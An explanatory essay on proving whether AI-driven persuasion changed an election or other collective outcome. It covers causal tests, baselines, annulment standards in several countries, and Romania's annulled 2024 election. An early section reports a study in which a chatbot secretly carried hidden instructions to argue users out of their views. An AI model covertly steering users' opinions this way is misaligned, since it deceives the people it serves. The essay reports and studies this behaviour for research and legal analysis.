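# Proving that AI influence changed an election or another collective outcome: standards of evidence

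## What does it mean to say that AI changed a collective outcome?

A collective outcome is a result that many people's choices produce together, such as who wins an election or how many parents vaccinate their children. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can influence those choices. A chatbot can argue with a voter one to one, a text or video generator can produce thousands of pieces of campaign material, and a recommendation algorithm picks which posts a person sees. When someone uses such a system to push people towards an outcome and that outcome occurs, a court or an electoral commission may have to decide whether the AI changed the result.

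"AI changed the result" sounds like a single claim, but it contains five:

1. An AI system did something, such as sending messages or ranking posts.
2. People saw or heard what it produced.
3. Some of them changed their view, or did something they would not otherwise have done.
4. The total moved, once everybody is counted.
5. The result crossed a decisive line, so that a different side won.

Evidence for one of these does not prove the next. For example, server logs and payment records may establish that a campaign ran without showing whether anybody read it.

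A recent field experiment suggests how much of AI's persuasive effect can be lost in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for all participants, and by the end 60% of the group had encountered it. On a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, the covert arguments moved people by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 21 points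 for one openly persuasive conversation.

Missing exposure explains only a little of that gap. Even if the whole 1-point shift came from the 60% who met the topic, those people moved by less than 2 points. The rest is probably because each of them got so little persuasion, since the chatbot was told to mention the policy only in passing, at most once in a relevant session. So an investigator who found hidden instructions like these in a commercial chatbot would have good proof of what the AI did but would still know very little about its effect.

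Opinions and actions need separate evidence too. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that shifted opinion most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the earlier study, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05), though a sample that small could have hidden a modest relationship. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who did. A poll showing that opinion moved towards a candidate therefore doesn't establish that anybody voted differently.

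The effect on the collective outcome also depends on more than how a message changes the people it persuades. Some people react against it, some pass it on to friends who never saw it, and the other side may respond with its own campaign. Working backwards from the result does not help much, because a surprise win for the candidate the AI favoured is what one would expect if the campaign worked, but also if it did nothing and the polls were wrong.

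### An invented election

A hypothetical election illustrates the arithmetic of the decisive line. Four million people vote, and candidate A beats candidate B by 40,000 votes, 2,020,000 to 1,980,000. It then emerges that somebody ran a covert AI campaign for A.

A voter who switches from B to A changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, because B loses one and A gains one. Undoing 20,000 switches would therefore erase A's 40,000-vote lead and leave the candidates tied at two million each. If the campaign only switched votes, A would have lost without it only if it switched more than 20,000 voters, which is half of one percent of everyone who voted. Bringing out a supporter of A who would otherwise have stayed at home changes the gap by one vote, as does keeping a supporter of B at home, so a campaign that only affected turnout would have needed to influence more than 40,000 people.

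A real campaign would probably do some of each. If *s* is the net number of voters who switched from B to A, and *t* is the number of extra A voters plus the number of B voters who stayed at home, the campaign decided the election only if

2*s* + *t* > 40,000.

With 12,000 switches and 17,000 extra A voters, for example, the left side is 2 × 12,000 + 17,000 = 41,000, just enough to overturn the margin. The difference between persuading and mobilising matters partly because a switched vote counts twice. If AI turns out to be better at getting existing supporters to vote than at winning over opponents, then to overturn the same margin it would have to mobilise about twice as many people as it would have had to persuade.

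### Compared with what?

The claim that the campaign changed the result is a claim about an election that never took place. It depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the campaign's influence if everything else had been the same. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits David Hume with the first explicit definition of a cause in these terms. He wrote in 1748 of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

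Lawyers call this the but-for test. Something is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, a teaching text for law students, stress that such a cause must be necessary but need not be enough by itself. Flipping a switch lights a room only if the bulb and the wiring work. A win by 40,000 votes out of four million may have many but-for causes. Rain in B's strongest city could be one and the AI campaign another, and neither would be less of a cause because of the other.

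It is hard to say what would have happened without the campaign because that depends on what would have replaced it. The alternative could be no AI at all, the same AI used lawfully (say, with a label telling voters who paid for it), or human campaigners doing the same job. Suppose the covert campaign switched 25,000 voters, and someone could work out how many each alternative would have switched.

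| What replaces the covert AI campaign | Voters it would have switched to A | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | B, by 10,000 |
| The same AI with an open label | 12,000 | A, by 14,000 |
| Human campaigners with the same budget | 8,000 | A, by 6,000 |

The votes are the same throughout, yet the AI changed the winner only if the alternative was no campaign at all.

Which baseline to use depends on the complaint. In Gold and colleagues' example of a car accident, the question is whether Joe's *speeding* caused Steve's concussion, so the court imagines Joe driving at a legal speed rather than staying at home. Similarly, if the wrong was hiding who was behind the messages, the natural comparison is the labelled campaign. Somebody who wants to know whether AI gives campaigners a power they lacked before should compare it with human campaigners. A voter who wonders whether A would be in office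 without the AI is asking about a world where nothing took the AI's place.

Even "no AI" is ambiguous. B's side may have used AI as well, and many voters will have asked a chatbot about the candidates, so removing A's covert campaign is different from removing AI from the whole election. Setting limits on AI risk raises much the same problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is often unclear whether to measure added risk against a world with or without current AI systems, and whether to count a company's own systems or only those of its competitors. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced AI still use differing baselines, including human performance, and a shifting baseline can let the total risk grow unnoticed. Similarly, if each AI election campaign is judged against the amount of AI campaigning that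 was normal last time, its added effect may look small every time, even if the total effect is growing.

### The test, the standard and the burden

Courts and other bodies use three broad kinds of test for causation. Under a counterfactual test, such as the but-for test, they ask what would have happened without the influence. Under a threshold test, they ask whether the influence was large or serious enough, and they need not work out who would have won. Under a probabilistic test, they ask how likely it is that the influence affected the outcome.

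These tests can give different answers on the same facts. Suppose investigators' best estimate is that the campaign switched 15,000 voters, but the true number could be from 5,000 to 25,000. On the best estimate, A would have won by 10,000 votes without the campaign, so the claim fails the but-for test. A secret operation that swayed 15,000 people might still be serious enough to pass a threshold test. And because the range extends past 20,000, the number of switched votes needed to change the winner, there is some chance the campaign decided the election, which may be enough under a probabilistic test.

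All of these are causal tests, which describe the link somebody has to show. They are separate from the standard of proof, which is how sure the decision-maker must be that the link exists, and from the burden of proof, which determines who must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts*, issued in January 2025 by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, covers the causal test, the standard of proof and the burden of proof. The causal test, which comes from international standards, is whether irregularities (breaches of the election rules) "may have affected the outcome". The Commission found that the standard of proof varies by country. In some, a judge has to find an effect more likely than not, while in others a possible effect is enough. The burden of proof generally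 lies with whoever disputes the result, though the Commission adds that a court acting on its own initiative has to explain what evidence convinced it.

The phrase "may have" makes it easy to confuse the causal test with the standard of proof. A judge who puts the chance that the campaign moved more than 20,000 voters at 30% cannot find it more likely than not that the campaign changed the result, but could be almost certain that it *may have* changed the result. If the evidence is too weak to support any estimate, the challenger loses because they bear the burden of proof, even if the campaign did put A in office.

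### Can it, and did it?

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments done at other times, on people other than those who produced the outcome in question. Courts have long faced the same difficulty in cases about drugs and poisons. They distinguish general causation, which means that something *can* produce an effect of this kind, from specific causation, which means that it *did* produce the effect in this case.

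Smoking is the standard example. The *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, describes research from the 1950s in which people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This research helped to establish general causation, but as Gold and colleagues point out, it did not identify which smokers with lung cancer had got it from smoking. Regulators can often act on general causation alone, because they deal with risks to whole populations, but a patient who sues has to prove specific causation as well.

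The chatbot experiments are evidence of general causation, because they establish that a conversation with an AI can change opinions and get people to sign petitions. Showing that one particular campaign had such an effect also requires, among other things, knowing the dose. Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025), in *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, treat the relation between dose and response as fundamental to specific causation, since a chemical that is harmful in one amount may be harmless in a smaller one. Persuasion seems to be similar. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants whose chatbot favoured basic income had an average of three conversations mentioning it in eight weeks. A 21-point effect from one long, open argument is a poor guide to the effect of three passing mentions.

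Proving that AI changed an election is easier in one respect than proving in a lawsuit what caused an illness, because a reliable count of the voters who switched would be enough, without identifying all 20,000. It is harder in two other respects. A few diseases have only one known cause, so the cause can be inferred from the diagnosis, but a vote for A looks the same whatever the voter's reasons. Researchers can also compare thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers, but this election happened only once, and there is no second electorate that wasn't exposed to the campaign.

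### Outcomes with no winning line

Some collective outcomes have no single deciding threshold. Suppose the share of children in a region who get a certain vaccine falls from 93% to 89% after AI-written messages against it spread online. The messages changed the outcome in a trivial sense if they put off even one family, so it is more useful to ask how many of the four percentage points they account for. If they account for one point, they left 1,000 more children in every 100,000 unvaccinated, which matters whatever caused the other three points. An effect of the same size in an election might not change who wins.

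The choice of baseline is still a problem, because vaccination might have been falling anyway and people were spreading rumours about vaccines long before chatbots. There is also less direct evidence about vaccination than about opinions or petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested acts that required little of people, and they list vaccination among the higher-stakes behaviours to which their results may not apply. Specific causation can matter here too. If an unvaccinated child fell ill and the parents sued whoever sent the messages, an estimate for the whole region would not be enough, and the parents would have to show that the messages had changed their own decision.

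## What must be shown before an election is annulled?

Courts that hear election disputes usually ask whether somebody broke the election rules and whether the breach could have affected the result. They rarely ask whether it actually did. A challenge over a covert AI campaign can therefore fail because the campaign broke no election rule, or because the challenger cannot tie it to enough votes.

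The Venice Commission dealt with both problems in its urgent report of January 2025, which its members endorsed that March as CDL-AD(2025)003. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had asked for guidance after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The guidance does not bind courts, but Grabenwarter (2026), one of its drafters, describes the Commission's opinions as reference points for judges in *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*. He notes that the European Court of Human Rights has already used this one in *Bradshaw v United Kingdom*, a case about alleged Russian interference.

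### Proven facts, possible effect

Under the Commission's two-step test, a court needs clearly established facts that prove significant irregularities, and those irregularities must have distorted the result. The Commission reads "must have distorted" in the light of the looser "may have affected" test, so the court need not firmly establish that the irregularities affected the result.

The looser standard applies only to the second step. If a losing candidate alleges that a foreign company secretly paid for a chatbot campaign, the court has to establish that the company paid and that paying was illegal. It can't annul the election just because the company may have paid. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this rule in its ruling on chaotic voting in Berlin, summarized in its *Bundestag elections must be repeated in 455 of 2,256 polling districts* (2023). The complainants wanted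 the court to assume that problems had also occurred at polling stations whose records didn't mention any. The court refused, because a complaint fails when nobody can establish whether an error took place.

This first step could be hard to complete when the campaign was covert, since intelligence agencies may hold the best evidence. The Venice Commission says a court should not annul an election solely on classified intelligence, because nobody outside the court could check its reasoning.

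On the second step, the Commission says that requiring proof of an actual effect would set "too high a hurdle". It doesn't argue the point there, but it gives reasons elsewhere in its report. When officials lose ballots or count some twice, a court can often work out the probable effect from the number of votes affected, or by comparing the result with those of similar polling stations. Courts have no such figures when somebody breaks the campaign rules. The ballot is secret, and many voters could not say what decided their vote even if a judge were allowed to ask them. If courts insisted on proof, even a gross breach of the campaign rules could never lead to an annulment, and those rules "would lose their effectiveness".

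The Commission still wants a high threshold. The irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, though the Commission doesn't quantify how much doubt is enough. A court may add up many small breaches that would not matter separately. Their combined impact on the result counts more than how serious each breach was.

### From "more likely than not" to "could have"

The Venice Commission places Norway and Romania among the countries with the more demanding test, which requires an effect to be more likely than not. Norway's provision on which municipalities must vote again requires "a preponderance of probability" that the breach influenced how votes were divided between party lists. This standard requires a high degree of certainty about a fairly modest effect, since a breach can influence how votes divide without changing who wins.

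Germany's standard is lower. In the Commission's translation, there must be "a concrete and not entirely remote possibility", judged by general life experience, that the error affected who got seats. In Berlin's 2021 federal election, some polling stations ran out of ballot papers and some voters queued for more than an hour. The Federal Constitutional Court thought it rather likely that people had gone home without voting. The Social Democrats needed 802 more party votes for an extra seat, and the court found a specific possibility that the missing voters would have supplied them. It dismissed another error, votes by a few ineligible people, because no seat would have changed hands even if they had all backed the same party.

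The Austrian test is the easiest of these to meet, at least for breaches in the counting of votes. In the presidential run-off of May 2016, Alexander Van der Bellen beat Norbert Hofer by 30,863 votes. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) found that officials in several districts had opened or counted postal votes without properly involving the election boards, on which the parties have representatives. No witness had seen any sign of manipulation, and the postal results in those districts were not statistically unusual. The court nevertheless considered what would have happened if all 77,769 postal votes affected in 11 districts had been for Hofer. He would have led by 53,738 votes, so the court held that the breaches "could have" influenced the outcome and annulled the election.

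Without the affected votes, Van der Bellen would still have led by 24,031. Hofer could have been the rightful winner only if someone had switched about 15,000 of his votes to Van der Bellen. The court accepted that large-scale manipulation was unlikely but held that likelihood was the wrong criterion. It reasoned that individuals can hardly ever prove tampering, so the counting rules exist to rule out the possibility. Van der Bellen won again in December, but a repeat election takes place under changed circumstances, so that result doesn't settle who would have won a properly run count in May.

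The court's second ground for annulment bears more directly on persuasion. The electoral authority had given early results to about 20 media and research organisations while people were still voting, and reports that Hofer's victory was "pretty certain" spread on social media. The court concluded that the leak could have had an influence because the result was close and the information had spread nationwide, though it had no estimate of how many voters the reports swayed.

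That reasoning would not apply to a privately run AI campaign, however effective. The leak counted because a state body was responsible for it. The court said the constitutional principle of free elections is not meant to prevent "purely private exertion of influence", even on large numbers of people. It therefore rejected the complaint by Hofer's side that people had put pressure on others by posting pictures of their completed ballot papers. Austrian law thus requires very little evidence of an effect once a relevant breach exists, but it does not treat much political persuasion as a breach.

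### The English rules

English law has different tests for official mistakes and for misconduct by campaigners. The leading case on official mistakes is *Morgan v Simpson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1974. A candidate for the Greater London Council had won by 11 votes after officials rejected 44 ballot papers that polling staff had forgotten to stamp. If officials had counted those papers, the other candidate would have won by seven. The court declared the election void because a breach that affects the result is enough, even if officials otherwise ran the election well. It also held that if officials ran an election so badly that it was not substantially in accordance with the law, the election is void whatever the effect on the result.

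Causation was unusually easy to establish in *Morgan* because the 44 papers still existed, so the court could count them and see what would have happened. In effect, it could apply a but-for test with almost no uncertainty, which nobody challenging a persuasion campaign will be able to do.

Misconduct by campaigners falls under the Representation of the People Act 1983. Section 164 makes an election void if corrupt or illegal practices in the winner's favour were so widespread that they "may be reasonably supposed to have affected the result". Because of the word "reasonably", a theoretical possibility is not enough, but proof is not required. The Venice Commission notes that Malta's constitution has nearly the same wording. That constitution also explicitly lists foreign influence as a possible ground for annulment.

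Under section 159, an election can also be annulled without proof that misconduct won any votes. The election is void if an election court finds that the winner or the winner's agents committed a corrupt or illegal practice. Who ran a covert AI campaign could therefore matter more than whether it affected the vote.

### When the bad votes can be counted

American courts often deal with votes that were certainly irregular but can't be traced to a candidate. They compare the number of these votes with the winning margin. If there are fewer than the margin, removing them can't change the winner. If there are more, whether removing them would change the winner depends on how they were split between the candidates.

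Finkelstein and Robbins (1973), in *Mathematical Probability in Election Challenges*, showed how to calculate the chance of a reversal. They treat the bad votes as a random draw from all the votes cast. On average, such a draw divides between the candidates in the same way as the whole vote, so removing it usually leaves the winner ahead. The lead disappears only if, by chance, the winner's bad votes outnumber the loser's by at least the margin. With *n* votes in total, a margin of *d* and *k* bad votes,

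*z* = *d* × √((*n* − *k*)/(*nk*)).

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations between the average draw and one that would wipe out the lead. A standard deviation is the typical size of random variation. A table of the normal distribution (the bell curve) converts *z* into the probability of a reversal, which falls as *z* rises.

A 1968 dispute over a minor Democratic Party post in Queens, New York, shows how this works. Breitel (1968), in *Ippolito v. Power*, gave the decision of the state's highest court. The winner had 1,422 votes and the loser 1,405, a margin of 17 out of 2,827. There were 101 suspect votes, and 68 of these arose because the voting machines had registered more votes than there were signed voter cards. Nobody had any evidence of fraud. The formula gives

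*z* = 17 × √(2,726/(2,827 × 101)) ≈ 1.66,

which corresponds to a probability of about 4.8%. Put another way, one would expect about 51 of the 101 suspect votes to have gone to the winner, and it would take 59 to erase the lead. (The formula ignores the fact that votes come in whole numbers. A closer calculation gives about a 6% chance that the lead disappears, including ties, and about a 4% chance that the loser comes out ahead.)

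The court upheld the order for a new election. It asked whether the irregularities were numerous enough to "establish the probability that the result would be changed", and Breitel thought that assuming such a likelihood "does not strain the probabilities". The court did not use the formula, which came five years later. In *Matter of De Martini v. Power* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals applied the same test and let the result stand.

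| Case | Winning margin | Suspect votes | Share of suspect votes the winner must have had for the lead to vanish | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ippolito* | 17 | 101 | 58% | New election |
| *Nodar* | 27 | 109 | 62% | New election |
| *Mack* | 74 | 232 | 66% | New election |
| *De Martini* | 62 | 136 | 73% | Result stands |
| *Acevedo* | 95 | 103 | 96% | Result stands |
| *Jacobowitz* | 157 | 172 | 96% | Result stands |
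| *O'Connor* | 165 | 160 | Impossible | Result stands |

The judges seem to have applied a fairly consistent threshold, somewhere between 66% and 73%. (In *Mack*, there was also a problem with some voting machines, which didn't show the right candidates' names.) But their use of "probability" is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. For *Nodar*, where 1,417 people voted, the formula gives a chance of only about 1 in 150, yet the court approved a new election. For *De Martini*, it gives about 1 in 13 million.

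If the bad votes are a random draw from all the votes cast, the chance that removing them will put the loser ahead is always below 50%, because a random sample is more likely to favour the candidate who got more votes. On that assumption, the courts can't have been requiring a reversal to be more likely than not, or they would never have annulled an election on this kind of evidence. One judge dissented in the decision under appeal, the New York Appellate Division's *Ippolito v. Power* (1968), on the ground that having more bad votes than the margin was not enough.

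There is good reason to doubt that irregular votes are random. Breitel worried that if courts ignored irregularities without proof of fraud, people would use "skillfully manipulated" irregularities to hide corruption. Anyone who arranged the 101 votes on purpose would have given them all to one candidate. The formula does not account for this possibility, and a modest chance of it would raise the probability of a wrong result well above 5%.

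### Why persuasion breaks the formula

In the invented election, A beat B by 40,000 votes out of four million with the help of a covert AI campaign. Suppose investigators learn that the campaign reached 500,000 voters, and they treat all of those votes as bad. The formula then gives

*z* = 40,000 × √(3,500,000/(4,000,000 × 500,000)) ≈ 53,

so the chance of a reversal is effectively zero. Yet if the campaign switched just over 20,000 of those people, about 4% of them, A would have lost without it.

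The formula goes wrong because the votes that a campaign has switched to A are all votes for A, not a random sample. Removing them is also the wrong correction, because removing a ballot changes the gap by one vote, while undoing a switch changes it by two. Investigators also don't know *k*, the number of affected votes. They may be able to count the people who received a message, but most recipients probably would have voted the same way without it.

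The Austrian court's arithmetic for postal votes errs in the opposite direction. By that arithmetic, the campaign "could have" decided the election because 500,000 is far more than the margin, even if every recipient deleted the message unread. Neither calculation uses any evidence of how persuasive the campaign was. To do better, a court needs an estimate of the net number of votes the campaign moved, with a range of uncertainty, which the ballots can't provide.

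### The campaign may have been legal

The challenger has to point to an irregularity before any of this arithmetic matters, and trying to change people's votes isn't an irregularity. The Venice Commission describes election campaigns as essentially information campaigns designed to convince voters. Freedom of expression usually protects political statements unless they cross a line such as hate speech, and opponents often call each other's policy claims disinformation. The Commission finds it "currently hard to see" how the form or content of candidates' messages could justify annulment, given how the European Court of Human Rights has treated judges' attempts to police such statements.

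In Britain it is an illegal practice to make certain false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. Phil Woolas, a Labour member of parliament, lost his seat under this rule in 2010 because his leaflets made false claims about his opponent, whom he had beaten by 103 votes. An AI-generated video of a candidate taking a bribe might fall under the same rule, but a chatbot's persuasive, even misleading, arguments about tax or immigration would not.

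Challenges to online campaigns are therefore more likely to concern money and disclosure. The Commission says that a judge should ask whether the campaign broke the rules on finance or transparency and, if so, whether the breach was significant enough that it may have influenced the outcome. Breaches could include accepting foreign or anonymous contributions, or hiding who paid for an advertisement. A campaign's success online is not evidence of a breach. It is also hard to tell whether user-generated support for a candidate is part of the campaign and therefore subject to the spending rules.

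This changes what effect the challenger has to show. If the breach was a missing label, the challenger has to show what effect the missing label had. In the version of the invented election where the covert campaign switched 25,000 voters, A would still have won if the campaign had been openly labelled, so the breach did not decide the election even though the campaign did. If the breach was illegal funding, and the campaign could not have run without the money, the effect of the breach is the same as the effect of the campaign.

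The Commission considers that interference by foreign states, media or other third parties can do as much damage as a breach by a candidate, and that courts should be able to take it into account. But in a number of countries, conduct by anyone other than candidates and parties, particularly the mass media, can't lead to annulment. Some countries also have a closed list of grounds, which may leave out newer forms of interference. Norway amended its constitution in 2022 so that parliament can order a new election after an extraordinary event, and the Commission gives disinformation campaigns as an example. But the event must have prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting, so false information about polling dates might qualify, while a campaign that changed people's minds would not.

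### How demanding should the test be?

The main argument for a low test is deterrence. If a campaign can hide its funding, win, and keep the office because nobody can count how many votes this gained, the funding rules give no protection in the elections where campaigns benefit most from breaking them. A demanding test also encourages concealment, because the better a campaign hides its activity, the less evidence there is of its effect on voters.

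But voters must also be able to trust that their vote is final. The Venice Commission treats annulment as a last resort and warns that cancelling elections over minor misconduct could lead to repeat elections, lower turnout and less trust in the courts. According to the European Court of Human Rights, annulling an election over minor or merely formal irregularities can infringe the right to free elections. A low threshold for annulment also gives the loser of any close election a reason to look for irregularities, and where both sides use AI tools, some undisclosed AI content will probably turn up.

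The objection is stronger for persuasion than for counting errors. When officials mishandle ballots, the number of ballots limits the possible effect, so even a lenient test excludes some claims. That is why the German court could dismiss the votes of ineligible people, and why 160 bad votes could not overturn a margin of 165 in New York. An online campaign may reach most of the electorate, and in a close race it is nearly always possible that it moved half a percent of voters. Unless the judge asks for some estimate of the effect's size, a test of "may have affected the outcome" excludes very few claims, and the ruling depends almost entirely on whether there was a breach. A lenient test might also invite sabotage, since a foreign government could run an illegal campaign for the candidate it opposes and then let investigators find it.

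Deciding whether to annul an election is harder when an influence campaign has spread across the whole country, because the court has no unaffected districts to leave out of the repeat vote. Germany's court follows a principle of minimum interference, under which it annuls no more of an election than the error requires, and in Berlin it could confine the repeat vote to 455 polling districts. In Austria, the nationwide spread of the leaked results was one of the reasons the Constitutional Court made the entire country vote again.

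## What was proved in Romania's annulled election of 2024?

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence agencies reported a covert TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. There is good evidence that people broke the rules on campaign money and labelling, but very little evidence of how many votes this changed, and the court didn't try to estimate the number.

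### Twelve days

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. Polls around the start of that month had put him below 1%. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, came second and was due to face him in a run-off on 8 December.

Romanian law lets the court annul an election if fraud changed who won or which candidates reached the run-off. After another candidate alleged fraud, the court ordered a recount, found no fraud, and validated the first round on 2 December. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary, points out that the judges had not asked for the classified material that the Supreme Council of National Defence had discussed a few days earlier.

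President Klaus Iohannis declassified that material on 4 December. The court received new complaints and said on 5 December that it would deal with them after the run-off. The next day it took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election, including votes already cast in the run-off.

The electoral authority then excluded Georgescu from the rerun, and the Constitutional Court confirmed the exclusion. Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. His win is not evidence of what would have happened in 2024 without the TikTok campaign, because Georgescu, whom the campaign had promoted, wasn't on the ballot.

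### What the documents said

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but were barely active until 11 November. Supporters received instructions through a Telegram channel on which hashtags and emojis to use, and how to alter copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original.

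The agency doesn't explain in the note how it arrived at 25,000, and the figures it attributes to TikTok are much smaller. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that put the hashtag #CG11 on all their videos. Only 76 of them existed purely to promote Georgescu, and TikTok linked most of the others to real people who were posting voluntarily. Another 83 accounts used the recommended emojis in 2,912 comments, and Georgescu's official account wrote almost a quarter of those comments.

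A second part of the campaign used paid influencers, as described in *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Romania's interior ministry had counted 130 influencer accounts, with more than 8 million followers in total. Through a marketing platform, clients paid the influencers to read scripts that urged people to vote and described an ideal candidate without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with messages presenting Georgescu as that candidate. The rate was about €78 for an influencer with 20,000 followers, and VIGINUM thinks these influencers didn't know what they were part of.

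The best evidence concerns money. TikTok confirmed that a Romanian named Bogdan Peșchir had paid $381,000 in a month to users who were promoting Georgescu, who had declared a campaign budget of zero. The intelligence service put Peșchir's total donations on TikTok at more than €1 million.

### Where AI came in

The court listed the hidden and unlawful use of "artificial intelligence" among the main problems with the election, but its ruling doesn't identify any AI system or explain what one did. The intelligence service's note doesn't describe any AI-generated text or video either.

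The AI system with the clearest role is TikTok's recommendation algorithm. According to VIGINUM, masses of posts and comments with Georgescu's name made the candidate look like an emerging trend, so the algorithm began showing related videos to people who followed other subjects. The intelligence service says TikTok classed many of these posts as entertainment, so its limits on political content didn't apply to them. People were manipulating the algorithm, which wasn't itself arguing with voters as a chatbot might. The natural counterfactual is therefore the same algorithm without the coordinated posting, rather than TikTok without an algorithm.

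It is unclear how many of the 25,000 accounts were automated. Each had its own internet address, with none of the shared infrastructure that often reveals bots. The agency took this as a sign of careful concealment, but 25,000 separate supporters would produce the same pattern.

### The five links

| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system did something | Coordinated accounts posted in ways designed to trigger TikTok's algorithm | Coordination documented, algorithm's response inferred |
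| People saw the result | 73.2 million views for one Georgescu hashtag in seven days | Documented, but not how many views the manipulation added |
| Some of them changed their view or their vote | None | Missing |
| The total moved | Georgescu rose in the polls as the campaign intensified | Inferred from timing |
| The result crossed a decisive line | None | Missing |

The views average about eight for each of Romania's 9 million TikTok users. But some people will have watched many times and others never, and some views may have come from abroad or from fake accounts. A popular candidate would also have had plenty of views without manipulation.

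The intelligence service asserts that the campaign for Georgescu "managed to ensure his victory in the first round". Its evidence is that he rose in the polls from under 1% to 6.2% in mid-November and 10.6% on 20–21 November. The timing fits, but a candidate who is gaining support for other reasons will also gain followers on TikTok. Georgescu's eventual share was also more than double his figure in the last of these polls. Either his support surged in three days or the polls had been missing many of his supporters, in which case they are poor evidence of when the support arrived. VIGINUM, which has no doubt that the manipulation took place, says that over-representation online isn't enough to explain a vote.

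The official count shows how large an effect the campaign needed to have to change who reached the run-off. Georgescu had 2,120,401 votes, Lasconi had 1,772,500, and the Social Democrat Marcel Ciolacu came third with 1,769,760. Georgescu would have missed the run-off only if he had fallen behind both of them. If the voters whom the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed at home, it had to win about 351,000 of them to make the difference, or one in six of Georgescu's votes. If they would otherwise have voted for Lasconi or Ciolacu, as few as about 233,000 could have been enough, depending on how they would have split between the two.

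Second place was far closer, since Lasconi beat Ciolacu by only 2,740 votes. If the campaign took over 2,740 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed who faced Georgescu in the run-off. An effect that small is easy to believe among over 9 million voters, but polls could not detect it, and nobody has shown that the campaign hurt Ciolacu more than Lasconi.

### How the court described the effect

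The only campaign figure in the Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) is Georgescu's declared budget of zero. The court found that illegal promotion and the abuse of algorithms had misinformed voters, and that preferential treatment on social media had the effect of "distorting the voters' expression of their will" (translated in Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, 2025).

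The court came closest to a quantitative claim when it said that Georgescu's extra exposure reduced the other candidates' online exposure in direct proportion. This claim is about what people saw, and the court cited no measurements for it. The court also concluded that the gap between his declared budget and the scale of his campaign raised suspicions about whether the election was fair.

So the court inferred the breaches' effect from their seriousness. It also avoided the stricter rule it had applied four days earlier, which required fraud to have changed the ranking. Instead, it relied on its general constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. In effect, the court applied a threshold test that grave breaches could meet even if they hadn't changed the result.

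### What has emerged since

TikTok's later disclosures make the account network harder to interpret. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) quotes the company telling the European Commission on 7 December 2024 that it had not found "any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts" tied to Georgescu's campaign. TikTok said it had found one covert pro-Georgescu operation, run from Romania, with fewer than 2,000 followers. Republican staff wrote the report to attack European regulation of online speech, and TikTok was answering a regulator that might fine it, so both had reasons to downplay the evidence. But the Romanian agencies haven't published data that would resolve the question.

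TikTok later reported removing a different network, of 27,199 fake accounts. According to TikTok, as cited by VIGINUM, these mainly promoted the far-right party AUR and supported Georgescu "to a lesser extent". AUR's leader, George Simion, had run against Georgescu in the first round, so if this was the network that the intelligence service had noticed, most of its activity supported one of Georgescu's rivals.

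In December 2024 journalists reported, citing evidence from Romania's tax authority, that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign that officials had linked to Georgescu's rise. Money from this rival party could still have helped Georgescu if other people hijacked the videos it paid for. But it would be odd to count that money as his undeclared spending, and the report weakens the inference that a large campaign must have had a foreign sponsor.

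The ruling does not mention Russia. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general called the annulled election "the result of a hybrid war orchestrated by Russia", according to the BBC's *Coup plot charges for former Romanian presidential candidate*. President Dan described the prosecutors' findings as proof of Russian meddling. Even if they are right, that shows only who was behind the campaign, not how many votes it won.

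The criminal cases are unlikely to supply that number. The investigative outlet VSquare reports that prosecutors have charged Peșchir with 265 counts of bribing voters, involving $879,000 in total. A conviction would establish that the payments were illegal but would not measure their effect. Georgescu faces separate charges over alleged far-right propaganda and an alleged coup plot. In April 2026 the Bucharest Court of Appeal ruled that the coup trial could begin, but that case concerns an alleged attempt to destabilise the country after the annulment.

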